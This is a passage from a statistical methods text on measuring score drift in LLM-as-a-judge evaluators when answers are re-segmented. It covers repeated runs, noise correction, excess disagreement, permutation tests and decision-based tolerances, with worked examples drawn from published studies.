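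In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe how they choose K, the number of repeats per item, for Inspect Evals, a public repository of more than 70 evaluations for Inspect. They first run a pilot of 100 randomly chosen items, ten times each. Using a criterion from Miller, they then choose K so that the average variance within items, divided by K, is much smaller than the variance of the item means. Beyond that point, more repeats hardly improve the precision of the average.

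To measure drift, the tester must apply the rule to the differences. In the running example, applying it to the original scores means comparing 36/K with 225, which suggests that a single run is nearly enough. Applying it to the differences means comparing 72/K with 16. These are roughly equal at K = 4 or 5, and reducing the noise to a tenth of the drift variance would take 45 runs. The tester can use the rule to tell when repeats stop helping, but not whether new answers would help more.

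A pilot also overstates the variation in drift unless the tester corrects for the noise left after averaging. With ten runs of each version, the averaged differences in the running example have a variance of 23.2, of which 16 comes from drift and 7.2 from noise. To remove the noise part, she subtracts the noise variance divided by the number of runs, once for each version. Wang tested such a correction on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, with five runs per question. Without it, the estimated variance had a relative error of about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions, because adding questions does not remove a bias that every question shares.

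Miller advises against lowering the judge's temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn noise into variation between items, which repeats cannot remove. Suppose a judge accepts a claim 55% of the time under the original partition and 45% of the time after a split. At temperature zero, if it always returns the more probable verdict, it accepts the claim every time before the split and never after it. The noise disappears, but the drift grows from 10 percentage points to 100.

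Changes in prompt wording have produced a similar effect. When Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0 in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, the variation between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the estimated variation between wordings rose from 0.011 to 0.054. They did not change unit boundaries, but their result is a good reason to measure drift at the temperature the evaluator will use.

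### Run order and model version

Pairing removes differences between answers, but it doesn't correct for changes in the evaluator over time. If an update to the evaluator raised every score by 3 points after the tester had scored the originals but before she scored the variants, a true mean drift of −1.5 would appear as +1.5. More answers or repeats would not reduce this error. The standard error would not increase either, because adding a constant to every difference doesn't change their spread.

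The remedy is to score the original and the variant of each answer back to back. If an update shifts all scores equally, the shift then cancels in every pair except the one the update interrupts. Choosing at random which version goes first prevents a gradual trend from favouring either. If there are repeats, the tester should finish one round of all the pairs before starting the next, so that the repeats of each answer are spread over time. Each scoring should also be a separate request, since a judge given both versions in one conversation can compare them.

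Interleaving does not help if the update changes how the judge responds to unit boundaries. The mean drift would then mix two judges' drifts and might describe neither. To prevent this, the tester should pin the model by requesting a dated version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. Pinning isn't always possible. Sunkavalli found that several model names on the platform could be redirected this way. Ayyagari used such names too, but checked that the version the platform reported stayed the same. Ayyagari had also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

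Testers who use a consumer chatbot as the judge may not be able to pin the model version. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) warns that a provider can change the model or its routing without notice, and uses daily averages of the responses to look for sudden changes. For one set of scores, the average stayed near zero because positive and negative scores cancelled, so the paper plots the average absolute value instead. A tester who monitors a few fixed answers for changes in the judge should therefore look at the individual scores as well as their mean.

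Pinning the judge's version does not remove rescoring noise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two pinned versions of a GPT judge and ran the newer one twice. Turnover among the top-scoring 30% of items was 27.3% between versions and 18.2% between the two runs of the newer version. Without the second run, one might have attributed all of the turnover between versions to the version change.

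### Answers that share a prompt

The paired formula treats the answers as independent, but often they are not, because several systems have answered the same prompt or one system has answered several questions about the same document. Answers to one prompt tend to have similar structures, so splitting their sentences may move their scores in the same direction. Five such answers then provide less information about the mean drift than five unrelated ones.

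Suppose that the 100 answers in the running example came from 20 prompts, with five answers each, and that half of the drift variance, 8 out of 16, was common to all answers to a prompt. That shared part averages over only 20 prompts, while the rest still averages over 100 answers:

Var(mean drift) = 8/20 + (8 + 36 + 36)/100 = 1.2

The standard error rises 17%, from 0.94 to 1.10. With four runs of each version, it rises 39%, from 0.58 to 0.81. Clustering matters more in the second case because repeats reduce the independent noise in each answer but not the shared drift. A study with many repeats and few prompts can therefore look much more precise than it is.

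Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this without requiring an estimate of the shared part. For each prompt, add up the deviations of its differences from the overall mean. Then square these sums, add them together, take the square root and divide by the number of answers:

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (D_ic − D̄) )² ]

Here c runs over the prompts and i over the answers to each prompt. If deviations within a prompt tend to have the same sign, their sums are large and the standard error grows.

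The size of the correction varies widely. When Miller calculated it for Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H. These figures are for scores, not paired differences. Subtracting paired scores removes the shared difficulty of a passage, so the correction for drift depends only on how similar the drifts within a cluster are.

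A small number of clusters also limits how well you can estimate the standard error. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect accounts for this in its confidence intervals by using the number of clusters minus one as the degrees of freedom, which would be 19 here instead of 99. If possible, it is better to collect one answer to each of 100 prompts than five answers to each of 20.

### These outputs or a wider population

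So far, the standard errors have treated the answers as a sample from a larger population, just as Miller explicitly treats benchmark questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population". Sometimes, though, the conclusion concerns only the outputs at hand. For example, a published leaderboard may rank systems by their scores on a fixed set of answers, and the question is whether re-segmentation would have changed those scores. In that case, the drift of each answer is a fixed quantity, and the only uncertainty comes from rescoring noise. The term τ² drops out of the formula, along with any correction for shared prompts.

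| Runs of each version, 100 answers | These answers only | Wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.40 |

If the target is a fixed set of answers, the budget is best used on repeat runs, because only they improve the estimate. Repeats are also needed to calculate its standard error, since the spread of single-run differences includes the variation in drift between answers. Using that spread gives a standard error of 0.94 instead of 0.85, which slightly overstates the uncertainty.

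*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, recommends that evaluators model such assumptions explicitly. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). The usual standard error, the SD of the results divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not across all similar questions.

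Feng and colleagues used 50 items to estimate how strongly two judges, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, depended on the wording of the prompt. The difference between the judges was −0.0125. The 95% interval was −0.0207 to −0.0044 when it allowed only for variation between repeated calls on those items. It was −0.0256 to 0.0005, which just includes zero, when it allowed for the choice of items. The evidence that the judges differ is therefore stronger for those 50 items than for items in general.

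If an evaluator will score new outputs, for instance as a training reward, the tester needs to estimate drift for the wider population of outputs. The standard error then accounts only for random variation in which answers are sampled, so the sample must resemble the answers the evaluator will score. If the tester selects answers whose sentences are easy to split, the estimated drift may not apply to answers with long, heavily qualified sentences, even if the sample is large.

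## Test statistics that subtract the noise

In the paired design, each answer contributes one difference, which mixes drift with rescoring noise. A tester can summarise a hundred such differences in several ways, each sensitive to a different kind of drift. Most of these summaries are well above zero even without drift, so the tester needs to know how large noise alone would make them.

The table gives four summaries for the running example, with one run of each version. The last column is based on the assumptions that the true mean drift equals the observed −1.5 and that drift and noise are roughly normal.

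| Statistic | Noise only | Noise and drift |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | −1.5 |
| Mean absolute difference | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Variance of the differences | 72 | 88 |
| Flip rate between the versions | the versions' own flip rate | the average of their own flip rates, plus the excess disagreement |

### Mean difference

The mean difference needs no correction because the noise averages to zero. It estimates the mean drift, with the standard error from the previous section, and is the right statistic for anyone who uses only average scores. But it misses drifts that cancel out because some answers' scores rise while others fall.

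The equivalent for verdicts is to count the changes in each direction. If two runs differ only by noise, changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass are equally likely, because both runs draw from the same distribution. A clear imbalance is therefore evidence of drift, even if the tester ran each version only once.

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, made such a count for text with typing errors. Their judges labeled each of 3,822 responses as supporting one of two people or neither. When just over a quarter of the words had typos, a small Llama model moved 240 responses from "neither" to one of the people and only 2 in the other direction. Noise alone is very unlikely to produce such an imbalance. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24, a difference that noise alone could easily produce.

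The paper also reports flip rates between the clean and corrupted text of 10.7% for Llama and 1.7% for GPT-5.4. Ryu and colleagues argue that comparing each judge with its own verdict on the clean text factors out the judge's instability. This is true only if the judge would return the same verdict when run again on the clean text. Three of the four judges probably would, because they ran locally and always picked the most probable token. GPT-5.4 is a hosted model, and the paper reports no reruns of it. The hosted judges that Ayyagari tested flipped between 0.13% and 9.71% of their verdicts when rerun with nothing changed, so noise might explain all of GPT-5.4's flips.

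### Mean absolute difference

Dropping the sign of each difference before averaging prevents opposite drifts from cancelling. Unfortunately, it also prevents the noise from cancelling. If the noise is normal with an SD of σ, two repeats of the same version differ by a normal amount with an SD of √2σ. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its SD, so

E|x₁ − x₂| = √(2/π) × √2σ = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.128σ

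With an SD of 6, sampling noise alone makes two scores of the same answer differ by 6.8 points on average. A tester who scored each version once and found that re-segmentation "moves scores by 6.8 points on average" could therefore have an evaluator with no drift. If so, scoring more answers would only bring her estimate closer to 6.8. Averaging four runs of each version would halve the difference due to noise to 3.4 points.

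Subtracting the floor from the mean absolute difference underestimates the drift. In the running example, the mean absolute difference is 7.6, only 0.8 above the floor, but the drift averages 3.4 points in absolute size. Independent sources of variation add as variances, not as absolute sizes, so a drift smaller than the noise raises the mean absolute difference by much less than its own size.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports both this statistic and the flip rate. Five judges scored responses from four benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 5, before and after changes to parts of the scoring prompt, such as the order of the score descriptions or the score labels. When Roman numerals replaced 1 to 5, GPT-4o changed its score for 16.5% of the responses in one benchmark, with a mean absolute difference of 0.19 points. At the other extreme, the same change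 altered 51.9% of Qwen3-32B's scores on another benchmark.

Li and colleagues compared all these scores with a single baseline run and reported no repeat of it. They set the temperature to zero and treated the scoring as deterministic. They describe repeats only for the reference scores, which they settled by majority vote after stronger models gave each one three times. Their results therefore combine the effect of the prompt with an unknown amount of noise. The formula above can't estimate that amount, because noise on a five-point scale is far from normally distributed. Most repeats return the same score and the rest usually differ by one point, so the noise floor would be close to the baseline's own flip rate, which they could have measured by rescoring the baseline once.

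### Excess variance

The noise correction described for pilot studies can also serve as a test statistic. In the running example, subtracting the noise variance of 72 from the observed 88 leaves 16, the square of the drift's SD. For averaged repeats, the estimate is

τ̂² = Var(D̄) − s_O²/R_O − s_V²/R_V

Here Var(D̄) is the variance of the averaged differences across answers, s_O² and s_V² are the within-item variances of the originals and the variants, and R_O and R_V are the numbers of runs.

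Unlike the mean difference, this statistic detects drifts that cancel out, but it is not very precise. A variance calculated from n normal differences has a relative error of about √(2/(n − 1)), or 14% for 100 answers. The error in the noise estimate adds to this.

| Runs of each version, 100 answers | Variance of differences | Part due to noise | Excess | Standard error of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
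| 1 (noise already known exactly) | 88 | 72 | 16 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 52 | 36 | 16 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 34 | 18 | 16 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 7.2 | 16 | 3.3 |

With one run of each version, the excess is little more than one standard error above zero. Repeats help more here than they do for the mean drift. For 800 scorings, 100 answers with four runs of each version give a standard error of 4.9, against 5.8 for 200 answers with two runs, whereas the 200 answers were the better choice for the mean drift.

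When there is no drift, the estimate will be negative about half the time. It is best to report negative values as they are, because a tester who replaces them with zero and then averages over several evaluators will find drift even when there is none.

Excess variance misses a drift that is the same for every answer. If re-segmentation took 3 points off each score, every difference would shift by the same amount and their variance would stay at 72. The mean of the squared differences detects both this uniform drift and drift that varies between answers. In the running example this mean is 90.25, and subtracting the noise variance of 72 leaves 18.25, which is 4² + 1.5². Its square root, 4.3 points, is the typical size of the drift in either direction.

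A single figure for the spread also doesn't show how the drift is distributed. An excess of 16 could come from moderate drifts in most answers, or from two answers that rise by 20 points, two that fall by 20 and 96 that don't move. Those four would matter a great deal to anyone who reads individual scores, and finding them requires scoring the answers with the largest differences more times.

The test statistic has to subtract the noise of both versions. Suppose there is no drift, but the variant has more units that the judge can score differently from one run to the next, so its noise has an SD of 8 instead of the original's 6. The differences then have a variance of 36 + 64 = 100. A tester who repeated only the originals would subtract 36 + 36 = 72 and report an excess variance of 28, which corresponds to a drift SD of 5.3 points.

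### Excess disagreement

For verdicts, the excess disagreement is the flip rate between the original and the variant, minus the average of the flip rates of each with itself. To see what it measures, suppose that the evaluator gives verdict k to the original with probability pₖ and to the variant with probability qₖ, and that the runs are independent. Two runs agree if both return the same verdict, so the three flip rates are:

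- original with variant: 1 − Σ pₖqₖ
- original with itself: 1 − Σ pₖ²
- variant with itself: 1 − Σ qₖ²

Subtracting half of each of the last two rates from the first gives

excess = ½Σ pₖ² + ½Σ qₖ² − Σ pₖqₖ = ½Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

The excess disagreement is therefore half the squared distance between the two sets of verdict probabilities. It is zero when the two sets are the same and positive otherwise, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel when you average it over answers. An estimate from real runs can still fall below zero by chance.

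If the only verdicts are pass and fail, the formula reduces to (p − q)², the squared change in the probability of passing. Because the change is squared, a drift of 50 percentage points gives an excess of 25 points, but a drift of 10 gives an excess of only 1, which would take thousands of answers to detect. If the drifts all go in the same direction, you can detect them with far fewer answers from the difference between the two pass rates.

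Excess disagreement also misses drift in answers whose expected scores stay far from the boundary between verdicts. Suppose the evaluator in the running example passes every answer that scores at least 70. An answer with an expected score of 72 passes 63% of the time, and a drift of −4 lowers this to 37%. Each version disagrees with itself in 47% of pairs of runs, and the two versions disagree with each other in 53%, so the excess is about 7 points. If the expected score is 90, the answer still passes more than 99% of the time after the same drift, and the excess is almost zero. That drift still matters to anyone who averages the scores, though not to someone who only needs to know which answers pass.

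### Why the variant needs its own repeats

Repeating only the original and subtracting its flip rate is not enough. Suppose the judge passes an answer 70% of the time in its original partition and every time after a split, so the pass and fail probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) for the original and (1, 0) for the variant.

| Pair of runs | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Original with itself | 0.42 |
| Variant with itself | 0 |
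| Original with variant | 0.30 |

The split raised the probability of passing by 30 points, but subtracting the original's own flip rate gives an excess of 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, which wrongly suggests that the split did nothing or even made the verdicts more alike. Subtracting the average of the two flip rates gives 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, which equals the square of the 0.3 change in probability, as it should.

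In general, using only the original's flip rate changes the result by half the difference between the variant's own flip rate and the original's. If the original had been the version with the low flip rate and the variant the one with the high rate, this would have given +0.30, more than three times the correct figure.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used the shortcut on judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether those actions comply with a written safety policy. They rewrote the policy without changing its meaning and measured how often verdicts flipped. They then subtracted the flip rate of three identical reruns with the original policy, all at temperature zero.

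Subtracting the noise changed how stable the judges looked. Some of the rewrites changed between 7% and 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, which would have made it look like the least stable of the four main judges, but 6.8% changed on a rerun alone. Its overall excess was only 1.1%. On a rerun, Gemini-3-Flash changed 1.1% of its verdicts, but its excess was 7.6%. The rewrite closest to a re-segmentation moved the policy's exceptions into a separate section at the front. It produced an excess of 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, while no other rewrite exceeded 3.0% with that judge. However, this rewrite reordered the judge's instructions, not the output that the judge was scoring.

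Some excesses were negative, including −0.8% for GPT-5.6-sol and −2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini on one of the benchmarks. Weng and colleagues attribute the −2.9% to the judge's higher flip rate on that benchmark's shorter records. But higher noise would not by itself make the excess negative if the rewritten policies were equally noisy. The cause may be chance, or the judge may have been more consistent with the rewrites, which nobody can check without repeated runs on the rewrites.

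The choice of anchor may also have contributed. The study took the majority verdict of the three reruns as the original's verdict, and a majority is steadier than a single run. If an answer passes 70% of the time under both policies, a single run disagrees with another single run in 42% of cases but with a majority of three in 38.6%. The excess would then be −3.4 points even though the pass rate had not changed.

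A positive result from this method is still good evidence of an effect, because the expected excess is zero or negative when the rewrite changes nothing. The size of a positive result is less reliable, and a negative result can occur even when there is a real change.

### Eight setups, each run at least twice

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured the noise of both instruction versions in every comparison. The study used 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard v2.0 benchmark and fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1, with a pinned model version and temperature zero, judged which answer in each pair was better, once in each order. The average of the two verdicts determined whether the outcome was a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini.

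The judge worked under eight setups, which combined three choices:

- Arena-Hard's own criteria, or criteria that put accuracy first
- reasoning before the verdict, or only the verdict's label
- no description of the task, or a sentence saying that it was coding assistance

Yorke ran the default setup (the first option in each case) three times and the other seven twice each, all on one day. All but four of the 17,000 calls returned a usable verdict.

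The three default runs gave aggregate scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores are close, but on average 21.2% of outcomes changed between runs (95% interval 18.4% to 24.1%). Most of these changes cancelled in the aggregate. Between the first two runs, for example, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

The table compares the other setups with the default. For each one, the excess is the share of changed outcomes minus the average of 21.2% and the setup's own flip rate.

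| Setup | Change in aggregate score | Outcomes changed | Own flip rate | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, task description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Label only, task description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, label only, task description | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |
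| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

In the first three rows, the aggregate hardly changed and the interval for each change includes zero, but all three excesses are clearly positive. For the accuracy-first criteria, the interval for the excess runs from 4.4 to 9.1 points. Comparing only mean scores would have missed this effect, and looking only at the 26.9% of outcomes that changed would have overestimated it, because noise accounts for about three quarters of those changes.

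The label-only setups had much lower flip rates than the default, so the choice of baseline changes their excess considerably. For the plain label-only setup, the excess is 28.2 points against the average of the two flip rates, 20.5 against the default's alone and 36.0 against its own. All three are large, so the conclusion is the same, but for the task description it depends on the baseline. The excess there is 3.8 points against the average, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.0, and 2.1 against the default's flip rate alone, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.5, which includes zero.

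Most of the label-only effect came from ties. With this setup, 31.4% of the prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties, and only 4.0% changed from one winner to the other. The excess disagreement counts all these changes equally, and it also counts a setup as different when the setup only gives the same verdicts more consistently. A tester who finds a large excess should therefore check which verdicts changed and what they became.

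Yorke calculated the intervals with a bootstrap over whole prompts. Each round draws as many prompts as in the original sample, at random and with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's runs, and recalculates every flip rate and the excess. After 20,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Keeping a prompt's runs together matters because the same prompts supply all three flip rates, and those that flip on a rerun also tend to flip when the setup changes. Prompts that a separate default run had scored as exact ties changed outcome in 43.4% of reruns, compared with about 5% for prompts with the clearest winners.

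The study varied the judge's instructions but not the partition of an answer, so its figures don't measure how much drift re-segmentation causes. The same method would work with partitions in place of setups. The 21.2% is probably high for a judge at temperature zero, because Yorke chose two models that were almost equally good, so many of the prompts were close calls. All the runs were on one day, so the noise may be larger over longer periods.

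Even so, the result makes single-baseline studies harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues reordered the score descriptions or relabelled the scores, GPT-4o's flip rates were between 15.6% and 28.4%. An unchanged rerun of a similar model gave a figure in the middle of that range, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### A permutation test

An excess above zero may still be chance, and the usual formulas for its standard error assume normal noise and a fair number of answers. A permutation test needs neither. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use one to test whether a change to a prompt alters the text that a language model writes. They draw several outputs with each prompt and compare how similar the outputs are within the original set and between the sets. Scores are single numbers,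 so the similarity step is unnecessary, and the test for one answer becomes:

1. Score the original k times and the variant k times.
2. Calculate a statistic T from the two sets, for instance the original's mean score minus the variant's.
3. Pool the 2k scores, pick k of them at random to play the part of the original, and let the rest play the variant.
4. Calculate T again from these shuffled sets.
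5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times, and count how often the shuffled T is at least as large as the real one.
6. The p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + B).

The test relies on exchangeability. If re-segmentation has no effect, all 2k scores come from the same distribution, so it doesn't matter which are labeled "original", and the real T is one of many equally likely values. The assumption fails if something other than the partition differs between the two sets, for example if the judge is updated after the tester scores the originals, or if cached responses make the repeats of one version identical.

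Suppose that three runs of the original score 71, 74 and 79, and three runs of the variant score 66, 69 and 70. The means are 74.7 and 68.3, so T is 6.3 points. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two sets of three, and only the real division puts the three highest scores in the original's set, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This is the lowest p-value possible with three runs of each, so it would be the same if every variant score were 40 points lower.

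| Runs of each version | Possible divisions | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

The two-sided values are twice as large because exchanging the two sets gives a difference of the same size with the opposite sign. Running more shuffles doesn't lower the p-value, because with three runs of each version, about one shuffle in 20 reproduces the real division. Even 10,000 shuffles leave the one-sided p-value near 0.05. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the tester predicted the direction before scoring. Testing many variants also calls for a stricter, corrected threshold, which three runs of each version could never reach.

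The shuffle has to move the scores themselves, not quantities calculated from pairs of them. Rauba and colleagues shuffled the similarities between outputs in an earlier version of the method, published in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), but changed this in 2025 because those similarities are correlated. Five runs of each version give 25 differences between an original score and a variant score, but all 25 are calculated from the same ten scores. Shuffling the differences as if they were independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

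With many answers, the tester shuffles scores only within each answer, because expected scores differ between answers. If each version is run once per answer, shuffling means randomly swapping the two scores or leaving them in place, and each swap reverses the sign of their difference. Five answers allow 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. With 100 answers, this limit no longer matters in practice.

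When each version is scored more than once, the tester can exchange either individual scores or whole sets of scores. In the running example, with four runs of each version, shuffling the individual scores within each answer tests whether re-segmentation changed anything for these 100 answers, and gives mean differences with an SD of about 0.45. Exchanging all four scores of the original with all four of the variant gives an SD of about 0.6, and is the right choice for conclusions about a wider population of answers.

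You can use the other three statistics in place of the mean difference. The shuffled values then show how large noise alone would make them, so you don't need a formula. You do need repeated runs, so that you can shuffle individual runs between the two versions. Swapping only the versions' scores, or their averages, reverses the sign of a difference but not its size, so every shuffle would give the same mean absolute difference.

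Rauba and colleagues also report a statistic that noise keeps above zero. When they told GPT-4 to act as a doctor before asking it a medical question, their measure of the change in its answers was 0.22, which was not significant. Telling it to act as a comedian gave 0.32, with a p-value below 0.001. Without the significance test, a reader might easily have taken 0.22 for a real effect about two thirds as large as that of the comedian instruction.

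The choice of statistic can change a test's result. Rauba and colleagues tried six measures of distance on eight such roles and describe the patterns as consistent. The roles did rank similarly across measures, but the change was significant for all eight under one measure and for only two under another. A tester who tries several statistics and reports the one with the smallest p-value will find drift too often, so she should choose one before scoring anything.

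A small p-value is evidence that the drift isn't zero, but it doesn't measure how large the drift is. In the running example, with 100 runs of each version, the shuffled mean differences would have an SD of about 0.09. The test would then usually detect a mean drift of 0.3 points, which is well below the tolerance of 2.

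## Setting the tolerance and reaching a verdict

A test with many runs can detect a drift too small to matter, while a test with one run of each version could miss a drift of 3 points, which may matter a great deal. To turn an estimate into a verdict, the tester needs a threshold. People often confuse two candidates, the difference that noise alone could produce between two scores and the drift that would change a decision.

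### What a single pair can detect

The difference between two scores of an unchanged answer has an SD of √2σ. If the noise is roughly normal, 95% of such differences are smaller than

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

With a noise SD of 6, this noise-based limit is 16.6 points. If one score of the original and one score of the variant differ by less than that, the difference is not evidence of drift.

Several fields use this limit under different names. In ISO 5725, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), it is the repeatability limit. The standard rounds 2.77 up to 2.8 to give non-statisticians a simple rule of thumb, which would make the limit 16.8 points here. Medical researchers call it the repeatability coefficient, a term associated with the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman. Bland's *What is the origin of the formula for repeatablity?* gives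 the same derivation and notes that some people round 1.96 to 2.

Clinical laboratories use a version called the reference change value to decide whether two blood tests from one patient really differ. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* credits the formula to Harris and Yasaka:

reference change value = z × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

CV_A is the variation of the laboratory's method and CV_I is the natural variation within one person, both as percentages of the mean. For creatinine, a marker of kidney function, these were 2.5% and 4.7%. With z set to 2.58, for 99% probability, the limit was 19%. For an evaluator, only the CV_A term remains, because the text of an answer does not vary from day to day as a patient's blood does.

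The limit is only as accurate as the noise estimate. Two repeats of each of the hundred answers would put the SD between 5.2 and 6.8, and the limit between 14.4 and 18.8. For scores on a coarse scale, ISO defines the limit as the smallest value that covers at least 95% of differences. If 88% of repeats on a five-point scale agree, 10% differ by one point, and 2% differ by two, the limit is one point, which covers 98% of differences.

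A difference beyond the limit is a reason to look at that answer again, but it doesn't prove drift. ISO likewise treats such results as suspect and calls for further investigation. Among a hundred pairs without drift, about five will exceed the limit by chance. The drift in the running example raises the expected number only to eight, so counting pairs beyond the limit is a poor way to detect drift.

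### Why noise cannot set the standard

Suppose a tester uses the noise limit of 16.6 points as her tolerance. If she switches to a noisier judge, with an SD of 12, the limit rises to 33.3 points. An evaluator whose scores move by 20 points under re-segmentation would then fail with the first judge and pass with the second, although the second is noisier and drifts just as much. Anyone who wanted an evaluator to pass could raise the judge's temperature. An evaluator with a noise SD of 0.6 would fail for a drift of 2 points, which might not matter.

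The limit also depends on how many times the tester runs each version. Under ISO's formula for comparing two averages, four runs of each version halve the limit to 8.3 points, and about 70 runs lower it to 2 points, the same as the tolerance. The tolerance itself does not depend on the number of runs, because it is the largest acceptable drift.

Limits derived from noise vary widely between blood tests. In *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, the 95% limits run from 3.35% for sodium to 103% for direct bilirubin. The bilirubin limit is wide because bilirubin varies a lot, and it doesn't show that a doubling is safe for the patient. Even so, *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* presents this kind of limit, the reference change value, as a way to judge whether a change is likely to be "clinically relevant". A doctor can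 detect a change from two results only if it exceeds the noise, but whether the change matters depends on its effect on the patient.

Evaluations of AI systems sometimes derive their margins from variability too. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets its margin at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the natural variability among human annotators. This is reasonable for testing whether a language model can replace one of those annotators unnoticed. If applied to drift, the rule would allow larger drifts on tasks where people disagree more.

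A common rule of thumb sets the margin at half the SD of the scores. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), which compares a small audio model with GPT-4o mini on listeners' five-point ratings, mentions this rule but uses a stricter margin of 0.25 points instead of the 0.44 the rule would have allowed. In the running example, half the SD between answers would be 7.5 points, almost four times the tolerance, only because the answers vary so much in quality.

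### Starting from the decision

A decision-derived tolerance is based on how people use the scores. Suppose users of a leaderboard treat two systems as different if their averages are at least 4 points apart. In the worst case, re-segmentation lowers the better system's average and raises the other's. If neither average moves by more than 2 points, the order cannot reverse, so half the gap is a safe tolerance. This would justify the tolerance of 2 in the running example.

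The worst case may be too pessimistic. If re-segmentation lowers both averages by 3 points, the ranking stays the same. A tester who cares only about the ranking can estimate each system's drift separately and compare the difference between the two drifts with the full 4-point gap.

When a system's average score has to reach a pass mark, the tolerance is the distance between the two. A system that averages 73 and needs 70 can lose 3 points. When each answer passes or fails individually, the tolerance depends on how many answers score near the mark. If the pass mark is 70 and the hundred answers also average about 70, with an SD of 15 between answers and noise of 6, a uniform drift of 2 points would change the pass rate by about 5 percentage points. If that is the largest acceptable change, the tolerance is again 2 points. If the pass mark were two SDs from the average, the same drift would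 change far fewer verdicts.

How much a change in scores matters also depends on what the selection is for. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a pipeline selected the top 30% of research proposals. When a newer Gemma model replaced the older one as judge, weak proposals lost points, strong ones gained them, and 39% of the selection changed. Yet human reviewers' ratings showed that the old judge's selection was almost as good as the new one's. Someone who only wants a good set of proposals could tolerate this shift, but a proposal's author might not.

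A tolerance for the mean drift does little to limit the drift of individual answers. In the running example, individual drifts have an SD of 4 points, so even if the mean drift were zero, about 62 of the 100 answers would drift by more than 2 points in either direction. Anyone who acts on each answer's score needs a separate tolerance, such as a limit on the share of verdicts that may change.

Averages and rankings can also need separate tests. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) allowed a difference of 3 points on a 100-point scale between two ways of presenting translations. Systems less than 6 points apart could still swap ranks within that margin, so they also tested the rankings, requiring a Kendall's τ of at least 0.667 between them. Kendall's τ is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order,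 so up to one pair in six can reverse. Whether that is acceptable again depends on which pairs reverse and who relies on them.

### A non-significant difference is not invariance

With one run of each version, the standard error in the running example is 0.94, and the 95% interval for the mean drift is −3.3 to +0.3. The interval contains zero, so the usual test does not reject the hypothesis of no drift. But the interval also contains −3, a drift well beyond the tolerance, so this result does not show that the evaluator is insensitive to the partition.

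If a non-significant result counted as a pass, the easiest way to make an evaluator look robust would be to score very few answers. With ten answers instead of a hundred, a true mean drift of −3 would go undetected about 85% of the time.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for "no effect" and found the phrase in 108 articles, almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Lakens points out that no test can show an effect to be exactly zero, but a test can reject effects large enough to matter.

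### Two one-sided tests

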